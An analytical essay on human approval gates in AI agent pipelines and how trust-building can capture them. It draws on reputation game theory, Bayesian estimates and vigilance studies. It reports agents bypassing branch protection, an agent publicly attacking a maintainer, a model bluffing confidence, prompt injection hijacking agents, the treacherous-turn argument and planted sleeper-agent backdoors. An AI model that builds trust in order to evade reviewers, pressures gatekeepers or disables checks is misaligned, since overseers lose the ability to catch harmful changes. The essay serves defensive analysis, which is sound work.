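# Human approval gates in AI agent pipelines and their slow capture through trust-building

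## What an approval gate is and how one can be captured slowly

An approval gate is a point in a process where work stops until a gatekeeper approves it. A gatekeeper is anyone with the authority to give that approval. Software teams used gates long before AI. At many companies, a second programmer has to read a change before it enters the shared code. Much of the work at these gates now comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. An agent can produce changes faster than a person can read them, and the gatekeeper may be the last person able to stop a harmful one.

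Gatekeepers can't check everything from scratch, so they rely partly on the track record of a contributor or agent, and review work from familiar names more quickly than work from strangers. This is usually sensible, but it means someone patient could do good work for a long time in order to get one bad thing approved.

### Four gates between a command and its users

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an open-source JavaScript library that miscounts the days in leap years. The library has one maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project and publishes its releases. A payments company uses the library in its web service. The fix can go through four approval gates before it reaches the company's customers. Gates work differently in different products. The details here are from Claude Code (a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic), GitHub (a site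 where programmers store and review shared code) and npm (the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages).

The agent first asks to run the library's tests, and the gatekeeper is the developer who set the task. In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a prompt shows the command, a short description of it and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. The agent waits for an answer, so time pressure comes mostly from the developer's own wish to get on with the work. If the developer answers yes, the command runs at once. If they choose "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code also saves a rule that covers later sessions in the same repository.

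In recent versions of Claude Code, however, a person often does not review the agent's actions. Interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where, according to Anthropic, a second AI model reviews them instead. The person is consulted when a rule requires a prompt for a particular command or, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the reviewing model has refused three actions in a row or twenty in total. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma behind such designs. With too many prompts, people approve by reflex, and with too few, an agent can do irreversible damage. The pattern it describes blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. It depends on sorting actions correctly, because a dangerous action classed as low-risk never reaches a person.

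Later gates cannot fully make up for a bad decision here. Code review covers only code changes, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that actions like running a command or reading a secret may never appear in one.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that a maintainer can accept (merge) or reject. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a project can require a set number of approvals from people with write or admin permission. These reviewers see the changed lines file by file and can comment on any of them. A pull request can stay open for months, so the limit is the reviewer's own time, and many maintainers have little of it. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found that maintainers of smaller projects were worried about a flood of submissions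 from agents. If a maintainer accepts the change, it enters the shared code, though a maintainer can still remove it with a further change.

GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a similar rule for Copilot, the company's AI assistant. If a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, and someone else must review it. The rule is weaker than it seems because repository owners and administrators can merge without any approval, and a project with one maintainer may have no second reviewer.

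In 2026 GitHub also gave administrators two ways to take a person out of the process. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets automated jobs run on Copilot's changes without a person's go-ahead. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes another, under which Copilot's own approval can count toward the number of approvals required. Both are off unless an administrator turns them on.

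Even where the rules require a person to approve a change, the record shows only which account approved it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined merges at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and where agents worked through people's accounts. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 merges into the main code passed a gate that required approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but nobody had recorded which approvals were which. The 27% comes from one company with three engineers, so it is weak evidence about other firms. The case does show that an approval can look ordinary even when no person has read the change.

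The repaired library reaches its users when the maintainer publishes a new version on npm. Since May 2026, projects have been able to put a gate at this step too. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue to which an automated process can upload the new version. The version stays there until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The maintainer sees the package's name, version, publisher and checksum, and can download the contents to inspect them but doesn't have to. npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one authentication. Projects can still skip the gate and publish directly.

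Approving a release is much harder to undo than approving a merge, because a published version can never change. After 72 hours, npm lets the owner withdraw a package only if no other package in the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. A popular library doesn't meet these conditions, so its maintainer can only attach a warning and publish a corrected version. In a small project, the same person approves both the merge and the release. The Python guide *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely*, from snarky.ca, recommends requiring an approval before publication and adds that the reviewer can be yourself. Approving your own release guards against an accidental or automated one, but it doesn't add a second person's judgement.

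Finally, the payments company takes the new version into its own service, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the company can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. The company can choose to stop people from approving their own deployments, and administrators can bypass the gate unless the company forbids it. The reviewer gets a notification and opens the waiting job. Following GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, they then select the systems the job will change and click "Approve and deploy". If nobody approves the job within 30 days, it fails. Once approved, it runs and can read the secrets stored for those systems, such as passwords and keys.

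By this stage the leap-year repair appears only as a version number in a list of dependencies. The company's reviewer is unlikely to read the library's code and relies on the maintainer having done so. An attacker who gets something past the maintainer therefore benefits from the trust that every later gatekeeper places in that maintainer.

### Three routes to slow capture

Slow social capture is the deliberate use of trust built up over time to get approval for what a gate exists to stop. The gate still appears to work, because the review happens, the right person approves and the log looks normal. Capture can happen in three ways, which the leap-year library can illustrate.

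One way a gate can be captured is for the gatekeeper to keep the role but gradually stop checking closely. Suppose a contributor sends the maintainer forty small, correct repairs over a year. The maintainer tests the early ones by hand, skims the later ones, and by the fortieth reads only the title. The forty-first contains a deliberate flaw, and the maintainer merges it in two minutes.

On another path, the attacker becomes a gatekeeper. The same contributor might answer users' questions and offer to take over the tedious work of preparing releases, until the grateful maintainer grants permission to merge and publish. The contributor then approves the harmful release personally. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar case at XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, where a contributor called Jia Tan became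 co-maintainer after a run of apparently legitimate patches. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, someone with write permission can give approvals that count and can dismiss another reviewer's objection if that reviewer is unavailable.

The attacker can also recruit or deceive an existing gatekeeper. Suppose the contributor befriends an engineer who approves deployments at the payments company, and helps her with real problems for months. He then tells her that an urgent security repair must go out before the details become public, and she approves it on his word. Unlike the maintainer who skims the forty-first repair, she consciously makes an exception for someone she trusts. If he had bribed her instead, the route would be the same, but she would know she was doing something wrong.

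The routes can overlap, and some suit certain gates better than others. Winning a gatekeeper's role makes most sense at the merge and release gates of open-source projects, which often choose gatekeepers from their contributors. At the command prompt, the gatekeeper is the user, and no contributor can be promoted into that role. The nearest equivalent is a user who, after weeks of good results, lets the agent act without asking. An administrator who allows an AI reviewer's approval to count has also made an AI system a gatekeeper, openly and without deception. Neither decision is capture in itself, but either could become a means of capture if someone had built the trust for that purpose.

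A track record can also be false from the start. In June 2024 Openwall (2024), a security project, carried a warning to maintainers about "reputation farming", in which accounts comment on or approve pull requests that were closed long ago and so seem to have contributed to well-known projects. According to the warning, the practice may seem benign. However, a gatekeeper who relies on an account's visible history may be trusting it for good work that never took place.

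### Theft, one-off deception and fatigue

Credential theft differs from slow capture, and has different remedies, because a thief who holds a maintainer's publishing key needs nobody's trust. npm introduced staged publishing after waves of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages using stolen credentials, and InfoQ (2026) quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan urging everyone who publishes there to turn it on. The extra authentication makes theft harder, but it doesn't help when a maintainer trusts the wrong contributor, because the maintainer can pass the identity check and still approve the harmful release. Switching a gate off also differs from capture. At Bashi AI, Manji found agents that suspended the protection of the main code around individual merges, and the recomputed records showed the gap.

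One-off deception, such as a single false claim sent to a stranger, needs no history between the two parties. Slow capture takes more investment, and although some cases are borderline, it includes any lie that succeeds only because of months of earlier good work. Pressure can also work without earlier trust. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, closed an agent's pull request, and the agent published an attack on his "prejudice". Shambaugh, whom the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, called it an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper".

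Approval fatigue is the related problem that is hardest to distinguish from slow capture. It is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless, and it can happen without an attacker. Anthropic gives it as a reason for building auto mode, noting that users accepted 93% of prompts. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further, arguing that prolonged use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires, so having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies of automation and reports no experiment of its own on approval gates. If the argument is right, an attacker may not need to wear the gatekeeper down, only to arrive after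 ordinary work has done so. A bad approval would look the same afterwards whether someone had planned for the fatigue or merely benefited from it.

### Who might attempt it

The classic attacker is an outside person or group who builds trust by hand. Each attempt takes months of competent work and targets a single project.

An attacker who uses an AI agent could build trust with far less time and effort. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent-run account named Kai Gritun that sent technically correct repairs to popular projects and quickly built a reputation that would take a human developer months. Correct repairs don't prove bad intent, but a gate that relies on track records is weaker if agents make them easy to build. An attacker can also take control of somebody else's agent through prompt injection, by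 planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. The agent's user then receives requests from a tool that has a good history but is temporarily following the attacker's instructions.

The remaining possibility is an AI system that tries to influence a gatekeeper for a goal of its own, with no human attacker behind it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) treats AI persuasion of human overseers as a threat that can unfold over a few interactions or over many. A slow attempt would be more demanding than a quick one, because the system would have to behave well for a long stretch, keep its aim across sessions and recognise the moment to act. Much dangerous behaviour by agents involves no attempt to influence a gatekeeper, as when an overeager agent deletes the wrong files. Anthropic lists overeager help and honest mistakes alongside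 prompt injection and misaligned goals as reasons why an agent might do damage.

The evidence therefore has to address whether trust earned through good work leads a gatekeeper to approve something they would have stopped if it had come from a stranger, or to hand over the role itself. It also has to address whether this still happens when an AI agent earned the trust. If a tired reviewer misses a harmful change that they would have missed from anyone, the gate has failed, but this is not evidence of capture.

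Two kinds of older cases look relevant: takeovers of open-source projects, and insider cases, in which people with legitimate access to an organisation misuse it by choice, under pressure or after being deceived. Both are analogies whose fit has to be tested. Open-source takeovers are a close match for the merge and release gates, where agents' pull requests reach the same maintainers. They are a weaker match for the command prompt, where the gatekeeper chose the agent and sees a command without a contributor's history beside it. An insider has a career, colleagues and a continuous memory of the job, whereas an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last, and its reputation rests on the work of many other copies of the same model. That could make patient deception harder for an agent to carry through, or it could give a new copy trust it hasn't earned.

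## When a good track record is evidence of good intent

A gatekeeper who trusts a contributor after forty correct repairs is inferring the contributor's motives from the quality of their work. The inference is sound if someone with bad motives would probably have produced a worse record. If a patient attacker would have sent the same forty repairs, the record is good evidence of competence but almost no evidence of intent. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for advisers, experts and job candidates. Their models omit much of what happens at a real approval gate, but they help show which assumptions the gatekeeper's trust depends on.

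### Sobel's friend and enemy

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) asked when it makes sense to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the basic game, a receiver makes a series of decisions, and before each one a sender reports on a relevant fact that only the sender knows. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. At the start, the receiver knows only the probability that the sender is a friend.

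In every round, both sides see how much is at stake. The sender learns which of two equally likely facts is true and reports one of them. The receiver acts on the report or ignores it, then finds out whether it was true. Reports don't directly affect either side's payoff, and lies cannot be punished by contract. Sobel also assumed that friends always tell the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*.

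The game is easiest to solve from the last round, where a reputation has no further use. If the receiver thinks the sender is more likely to be a friend than an enemy, an enemy always lies. If the receiver is more suspicious, constant lying would backfire, because the receiver could do the opposite of whatever the sender advised. An enemy then lies just often enough to make the reports worthless. If the chance of a friend is 40%, for example, an enemy lies five times in six, which makes each report true half the time.

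In earlier rounds, an enemy who lies risks its credibility, because friends never lie in this model and one discovered lie ends the relationship. Telling the truth also works against the enemy, since it helps the receiver. The enemy therefore compares the damage a lie would do today with the damage that intact credibility would allow later, and tells the truth while today's stakes are low by comparison. When a sufficiently important decision arrives, or when few rounds remain, the enemy does better to lie and "cash in", as Sobel puts it.

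An attacker will wait longer if they expect to remain in good standing. Suppose that 99 of every 100 changes let an attacker do one unit of damage, the remaining one lets them do 100 units, and they can strike only once. If the attacker has a 99% chance of still being in good standing at each next change, waiting yields about 50 units of damage on average, so they pass up the small opportunities. If that chance is only 50%, waiting yields slightly less than one unit on average, so they strike immediately. An attacker therefore has more reason to be patient in a stable project with a loyal maintainer than in a chaotic one.

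The receiver learns little in the meantime. If an enemy is certain to tell the truth about small matters, a true report about a small matter does not change the receiver's estimate of the sender. Pavesi (2017) makes this point about policy advisers, whose lies give evidence of their preferences while truthful advice keeps them hidden. In the promise-keeping game of Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), by contrast, a kept promise does raise the observer's estimate of honesty, because the observer thought an opportunist might well have broken it.

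*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board fills a post five times. One candidate is safe and always gives the board 0.5 units of value. The other is more capable, but the board puts the chance that this candidate is loyal at one in three. Loyal behaviour gives the board 1 unit and disloyal behaviour gives it nothing. If there were only one appointment, the board would choose the safe candidate.

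With five appointments, the board hires the capable candidate at least four times. A disloyal candidate behaves loyally for the first three rounds because the post is worth keeping, so the board's estimate of the chance that the candidate is loyal stays at one in three. In the fourth round, a disloyal candidate betrays the board half the time, so good behaviour is evidence of loyalty and raises the estimate to one half. In the fifth round, a disloyal candidate always betrays the board if hired.

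The board can expect about 4.2 units from this arrangement over the five rounds, against 2.5 from the safe candidate, even though it may well be employing someone disloyal. However, that depends on the stakes being no higher in the round of the last betrayal than in any other. Where stakes vary, as in Sobel's model, the harm from one bad decision can exceed the benefit of years of good work. This can happen when a software maintainer merges a hundred useful repairs and then a backdoor.

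### Reputations built to be spent

Later research found the same pattern in several settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the literature as showing that trust-building typically comes early and that later exploitation destroys the trust. They add a case in which a spy holds off using secret information for a while to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, studies an expert who recommends treatments to a stream of one-time customers who can't judge whether they need them. If customers know that the expert is an opportunist, the expert can do no better than always be honest, but if they believe the expert may be sincere, the expert can build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it. Sincere people therefore help make the deception possible, and an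 open-source project that attracts many of them offers good cover.

In Sobel's game the enemy can lie only once, because the receiver discovers every lie and knows that it came from an enemy. Of the model's assumptions, this one probably fits software worst. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and once found, it often looks like an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose own information is imperfect, such as market commentators. Because an honest adviser is sometimes wrong too, an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

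In Morris' model, an adviser may be biased towards one answer, and that answer is more persuasive when the decision-maker trusts the adviser to be unbiased. For example, the adviser's information might be right 90% of the time, and the decision-maker might start out thinking the answer has a 50% chance of being correct. If the decision-maker is 99% sure that the adviser is unbiased, hearing the answer raises that estimate to 89%. If the decision-maker is only 50% sure, it raises the estimate to 63%.

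In Morris's model, the good adviser also worries about reputation. A good adviser who wants people to listen in future may hold back true advice because a biased adviser would have given it too. When this worry is strong enough, the advice carries no information. Similarly, a sincere newcomer at a code gate who sees that a security check is faulty may hesitate to propose removing it, since an attacker might propose the same thing.

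An obvious response is to give newcomers small responsibilities and increase them over time. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, derived this arrangement in a game where the person receiving advice is the one who may have a hidden bias. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both sides raises the stakes over time. Each decision carries 4b² times the weight of the one before, where b is the size of the bias. If b is 1 and there are five decisions, the first carries about 0.3% of the total stakes and the last about 75%.

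The stakes grow at the rate that leaves a biased person indifferent, at every step, between behaving well and giving in to the bias. Some therefore reveal their bias early, when little is at stake. Atakan and colleagues also cite experiments by Andreoni and Samuelson, who had people play a game of cooperation and betrayal twice and found support for starting small. Open-source projects do something similar when they let a contributor submit patches, then review other people's, then merge. The weakness of raising the stakes at that rate is that whoever is still in good standing at the last step holds three quarters of them.

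### What a hundred good changes prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a figure on how much a track record should reassure a gatekeeper. Let p be the initial probability that a contributor is hostile. Let h be the chance that any one change from a hostile contributor turns out well, and s the same chance for a sincere one. After n good changes in a row, and treating the changes as independent:

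P(hostile) = p × hⁿ / (p × hⁿ + (1 − p) × sⁿ)

Suppose 1% of contributors are hostile. If a hostile contributor would have made the same hundred good changes as a sincere one, the record is equally likely from either (h = s), so the estimated chance that this contributor is hostile stays at 1%. The same is true after a thousand such changes.

Now suppose hostile contributors do slightly worse, as they may if they put less care into the work or try something small and get caught. Say 93% of their changes turn out well, against 98% for sincere contributors. A sincere contributor then has about a 13% chance of making a hundred good changes in a row, and a hostile one has about a 0.07% chance. After such a run, the estimated chance that the contributor is hostile falls from 1% to about 0.005%, or roughly one in 19,000.

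The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 200, even though the visible record is the same. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about how hostile contributors behave, which a maintainer usually cannot check.

A mixture is probably more realistic. Suppose that nine in ten hostile contributors are careless, with the 93% rate, and that one in ten is patient and as reliable as a sincere contributor. A hundred good changes then lower the estimate to about 0.1%. Further good changes don't lower it any more, because the record has already screened out the careless attackers and can't distinguish the patient ones from sincere contributors. A gatekeeper would therefore be wrong to ignore a track record, but it is least useful against the kind of attacker who attempts slow capture.

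### When trust loosens scrutiny

These calculations assume that the gatekeeper's behaviour stays fixed, which is unrealistic because people check less when they trust someone. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad changes when looking closely and none otherwise. If the reviewer goes from examining every change closely to examining one in five, chosen at random, the share of bad changes that get through rises from 10% to 82%.

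The table combines these rates with the three estimates above to give the chance that a contributor with a hundred good changes is both hostile and able to get their next bad change through. For a stranger whose every change the reviewer examines, this chance is 0.1%.

| How hostile contributors behave beforehand | Estimate of hostility after 100 good changes | Risk if the reviewer examines every change | Risk if the reviewer examines one in five |
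|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly like sincere ones | 1% | 0.1% | 0.82% |
| One in ten is patient, the rest careless | 0.11% | 0.011% | 0.087% |
| All are careless | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 0.004% |

If all attackers are careless, a reviewer who relaxes is still much safer than with a stranger. If some attackers are careless and others patient, relaxing cancels nearly all the safety gained from the good record. If all attackers are patient, a reviewer who relaxes is about eight times worse off than at the start and has no way of noticing.

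Lighter checking also makes a clean record weaker evidence of good intent. *How online misinformation works* (2025) observes that in human communication, violations have to be detected before they can affect anyone's reputation. In the example of the careless attackers, suppose faults come to light only in review. If the reviewer looks closely at all hundred changes and finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.009%, but if the reviewer looks at only one in five and finds nothing, it should fall only to about 0.4%. Both contributors have a hundred merged changes and no known faults, so a gatekeeper who counts merges will treat their records as equal, even though the estimate is more than forty times higher for the contributor who was checked less.

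Early mistakes can therefore compound. A few good changes lead to less checking, which finds fewer problems, and the resulting clean record seems to justify even less checking. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who understands it has a reason to make the early changes especially good.

### The price of a good record

A track record offers protection partly because it takes effort to build. Economists call an action a costly signal if sincere people find it worthwhile and insincere people don't. Education is the usual example. Sobel (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, mentions workers who invest in unproductive education to convince an employer of something the employer can't observe. The degree is informative only if the people the employer wants to avoid would find it harder to earn or would gain less from it.

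Useful contributions to a software project have worked in a similar way. If a good repair takes ten hours, to use an invented figure, a hundred repairs take a thousand. Sincere contributors benefit from the work because they use the software or enjoy maintaining it. An attacker gains nothing from the work itself, so one who thinks the attack is worth only five hundred hours of effort will go elsewhere.

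If an agent produces the same repairs with six minutes of supervision each, the total drops to ten hours. The attack is then worthwhile, so needing a track record no longer deters this attacker. The protection was never complete, since a well-funded group could always put in the thousand hours. Reducing the time needed matters mostly because it makes the attack practical for attackers who couldn't.

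Other numbers in the Bayesian example also change. If attackers and sincere contributors use the same model to write their repairs, their success rates should move closer together, making each good change weaker evidence of good intent. The share of hostile contributors may rise above 1% as contributing takes less effort. One person can also keep many accounts in good standing at once and wait to see which a maintainer promotes. The agent-run account Kai Gritun suggests that getting an account into good standing already takes little effort, whatever its operator intended.

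An account's age is harder to fake. A two-year-old account still takes two years to create, although someone can create a hundred of them in that time. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011), a study of online rating systems, notes that establishing a reputation takes time and resources, and that people invest them when later gains make up for it. A gatekeeper deciding how much a record proves therefore has to ask how hard it would have been to fake. That difficulty has fallen much faster for code than for, say, a career under a legal name.

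### A reviewer who tires

Approval fatigue also makes gatekeepers check less, whoever the requests come from. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models this for agents that ask permission to act. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets actions below a threshold go ahead, and escalates the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold gives the person more actions to review.

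In the model, the reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they start to miss dangerous ones. Each review beyond C lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, that chance is 60% at the 45th action and 20% from the 65th onwards.

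Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and tried every threshold. Here too, some thresholds produced too few prompts and others too many, and the best was somewhere in between.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
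|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, asking the reviewer about every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only 64% of actions lets through 42% of them. Turan also points out that somebody could deliberately overload a reviewer, and that this is harder when the guard escalates fewer routine actions.

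These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. The finding that full escalation is worse follows from the shape Turan chose for the fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Laboratory research has found that attention fades during repetitive checking, but Turan knows of no study that has measured the curve for people who approve agents' actions. The formula also leaves out rest, so a reviewer who returns the next morning is as tired as before. On the other hand, it assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, which is too generous.

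The classification of actions is uncertain too. Turan alone decided which of the 125 were dangerous. When a language model labelled them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-strict reviewer, agreement was only moderate. The exact optimum of 64% or 72% is therefore too uncertain to guide anyone's settings. The more general claim, that routine requests use up a person's limited attention, is probably true.

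The formula doesn't depend on who is asking, so it models fatigue rather than capture, but it bears on capture indirectly. If a reviewer can't look closely at every request, someone has to decide which ones get less attention, and a good track record is the natural basis for that decision. A team that follows Turan's advice this way will reduce fatigue, but it will also look less closely at requests from a contributor who has patiently built trust.

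### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about AI systems in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system whose goals conflicted with its makers' would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it misbehaved. It would stop cooperating once it was strong enough to succeed, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence of good behaviour later.

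In Sobel's terms, the developers are the receiver and the AI system is a sender of unknown type. Tests are the low-stakes rounds, and wide deployment with few checks is the important one. Sobel's enemy waits for an important decision, whereas Bostrom's system waits for power, but this difference matters little at an approval gate, because permissions are a form of power and gatekeepers grant them based on past behaviour. By the same Bayesian calculation, if a system with bad goals would pass every test that a system with good goals passes, then passing them doesn't change the developers' estimate of whether the system's goals are good.

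A plan can survive without memory if it is built into how the system responds. This is one reply to the common objection that the argument needs lasting goals, and that an agent with no memory of earlier sessions could hardly wait for months. Copies of a model share the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. If one copy is disposed to behave well except when the stakes are high and nobody is checking, every copy is, without having to remember the others. Agents can also keep notes and read the history of a code repository, which gives them some continuity between sessions.

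The reply answers the point about memory but not the harder problem of motivation. A copy that behaves well today gains nothing from another copy's betrayal next year, unless it cares about what other copies achieve. A system that cared only about its current session would have no reason to wait. Like the attacker with an insecure future, it would do the one unit of damage available now, and developers would have a good chance of catching it early. So the treacherous turn requires goals that extend beyond the session, even if it doesn't require memory. Whether current training produces such goals is an open question, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over this question.

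*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a language model can weigh present gains against its reputation when given a motive to do so. The paper studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user sees the outcome only after delegating, and then updates their opinion of the agent's honesty and ability.

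They proved that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. If the user took every report as honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck. Bluffing wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation for honesty, so the agent would bluff. The same reasoning applies to a trusted contributor whose harmful change looks like a mistake.

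Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true odds. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It responded to how much future fees mattered, but not very skilfully, because it underestimated how secure its reputation was and in some situations bluffed less than a perfect strategist would. The game was short and the researchers supplied the incentive, so the experiment is evidence about ability, not about whether a model would pursue such a goal unprompted.

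The other main objection is that training may remove hostile goals before a system can hide them. Training adjusts a model thousands of times, and early versions would presumably be clumsy enough to reveal their goals in small ways, like the careless attackers who get 93% of changes right. Developers would then correct them. A hidden goal that never affects behaviour in training also earns no reward there, so it isn't obvious why training would produce or preserve one.

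Defenders of the argument reply that training acts on what a system does, so it has nothing to correct in a system that already behaves well because it expects to gain from deployment later. Correction may also teach a system that hides its goals badly to hide them better instead of giving them up. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because they had planted the behaviour, the result supports the claim that a hidden disposition can survive training but is much weaker evidence that one would arise by itself.

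Unlike Sobel's receiver, developers can run the same model thousands of times, put it in staged situations where the stakes appear high, and study its internal workings. A maintainer can't do any of this with a human contributor. The staged situations make a track record more informative because they give a hostile system chances to behave differently from a sincere one, but this works only if the system can't tell them from real opportunities.

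## Experiments on people who check and approve repeatedly

Turan had to guess how quickly people tire when they approve agents' actions. But psychologists have studied similar jobs for decades, including airport screening and mammography, where nearly everything a person checks is harmless. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups also asked people to supervise AI agents and counted how many bad actions or planted errors the people caught.

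### Targets that are rarely there

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in simulated baggage scans and varied how often one appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. It is a concern for approval gates because harmful requests are usually rare too.

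Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, about 140 people found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. They also raised fewer false alarms, on about 0.4% of empty images instead of 2%. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, separates people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings from their willingness to report one. It measures the ability as

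d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The averages in this study give a d′ of about 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower one. By this rough measure, people could recognise targets as well as before but had become more reluctant to report them.

Other work puts more weight on attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. At an approval gate, a reviewer who has merely become reluctant to object should still stop a blatantly harmful change, but one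 whose mind has wandered may let it through.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, spread 50 cases with cancer and 50 without across nine months of a hospital's normal breast screening work, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their daily work than they did in this later reading, when half of the cases were positive. This is stronger evidence for real approval gates than the laboratory searches, because trained people were judging the same cases under ordinary working conditions.

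However, participants in these experiments had no contributor to trust. The researchers varied how often targets appeared in the whole stream, so the results explain why a reviewer might miss a harmful change from anyone. An attacker who sends a maintainer a lot of good work makes harmful changes a smaller share of the changes the maintainer sees. The search experiments don't show whether the maintainer would then become less careful with everybody or mainly with that contributor.

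### Warnings that people stop reading

An agent's request to approve a command looks much the same each time, like the security warnings that computers have shown for years. People quickly stop paying attention to such warnings. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

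Reading a repeated message faster is sensible if it hasn't changed, but it is dangerous when approving commands, because the box stays the same while the command inside it changes. *When information security depends on font size* reports that habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, can carry over to new warnings that resemble familiar ones. A developer who has approved two hundred test runs may therefore pay less attention to the first dangerous command than they would have on the first day.

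The brain-scan work has the usual limits of laboratory research. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, for example, scanned 22 people from a university in a single 60-minute session. But *When information security depends on font size* cites research that uses habituation to explain why people comply with warnings less over time, which suggests the problem outlasts one session.

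However, habituation doesn't make warnings useless. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) found in laboratory experiments that warnings still slowed people down before they made a mobile payment, most of all when the risk was moderate. A pause gives people a chance to reconsider but doesn't guarantee a better decision.

### Leaning on a system that is usually right

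Gatekeepers often have another assessment to rely on, such as a passing test, an agent's own summary or an AI reviewer's verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A maintainer who merges a harmful change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with it has made an error of omission.

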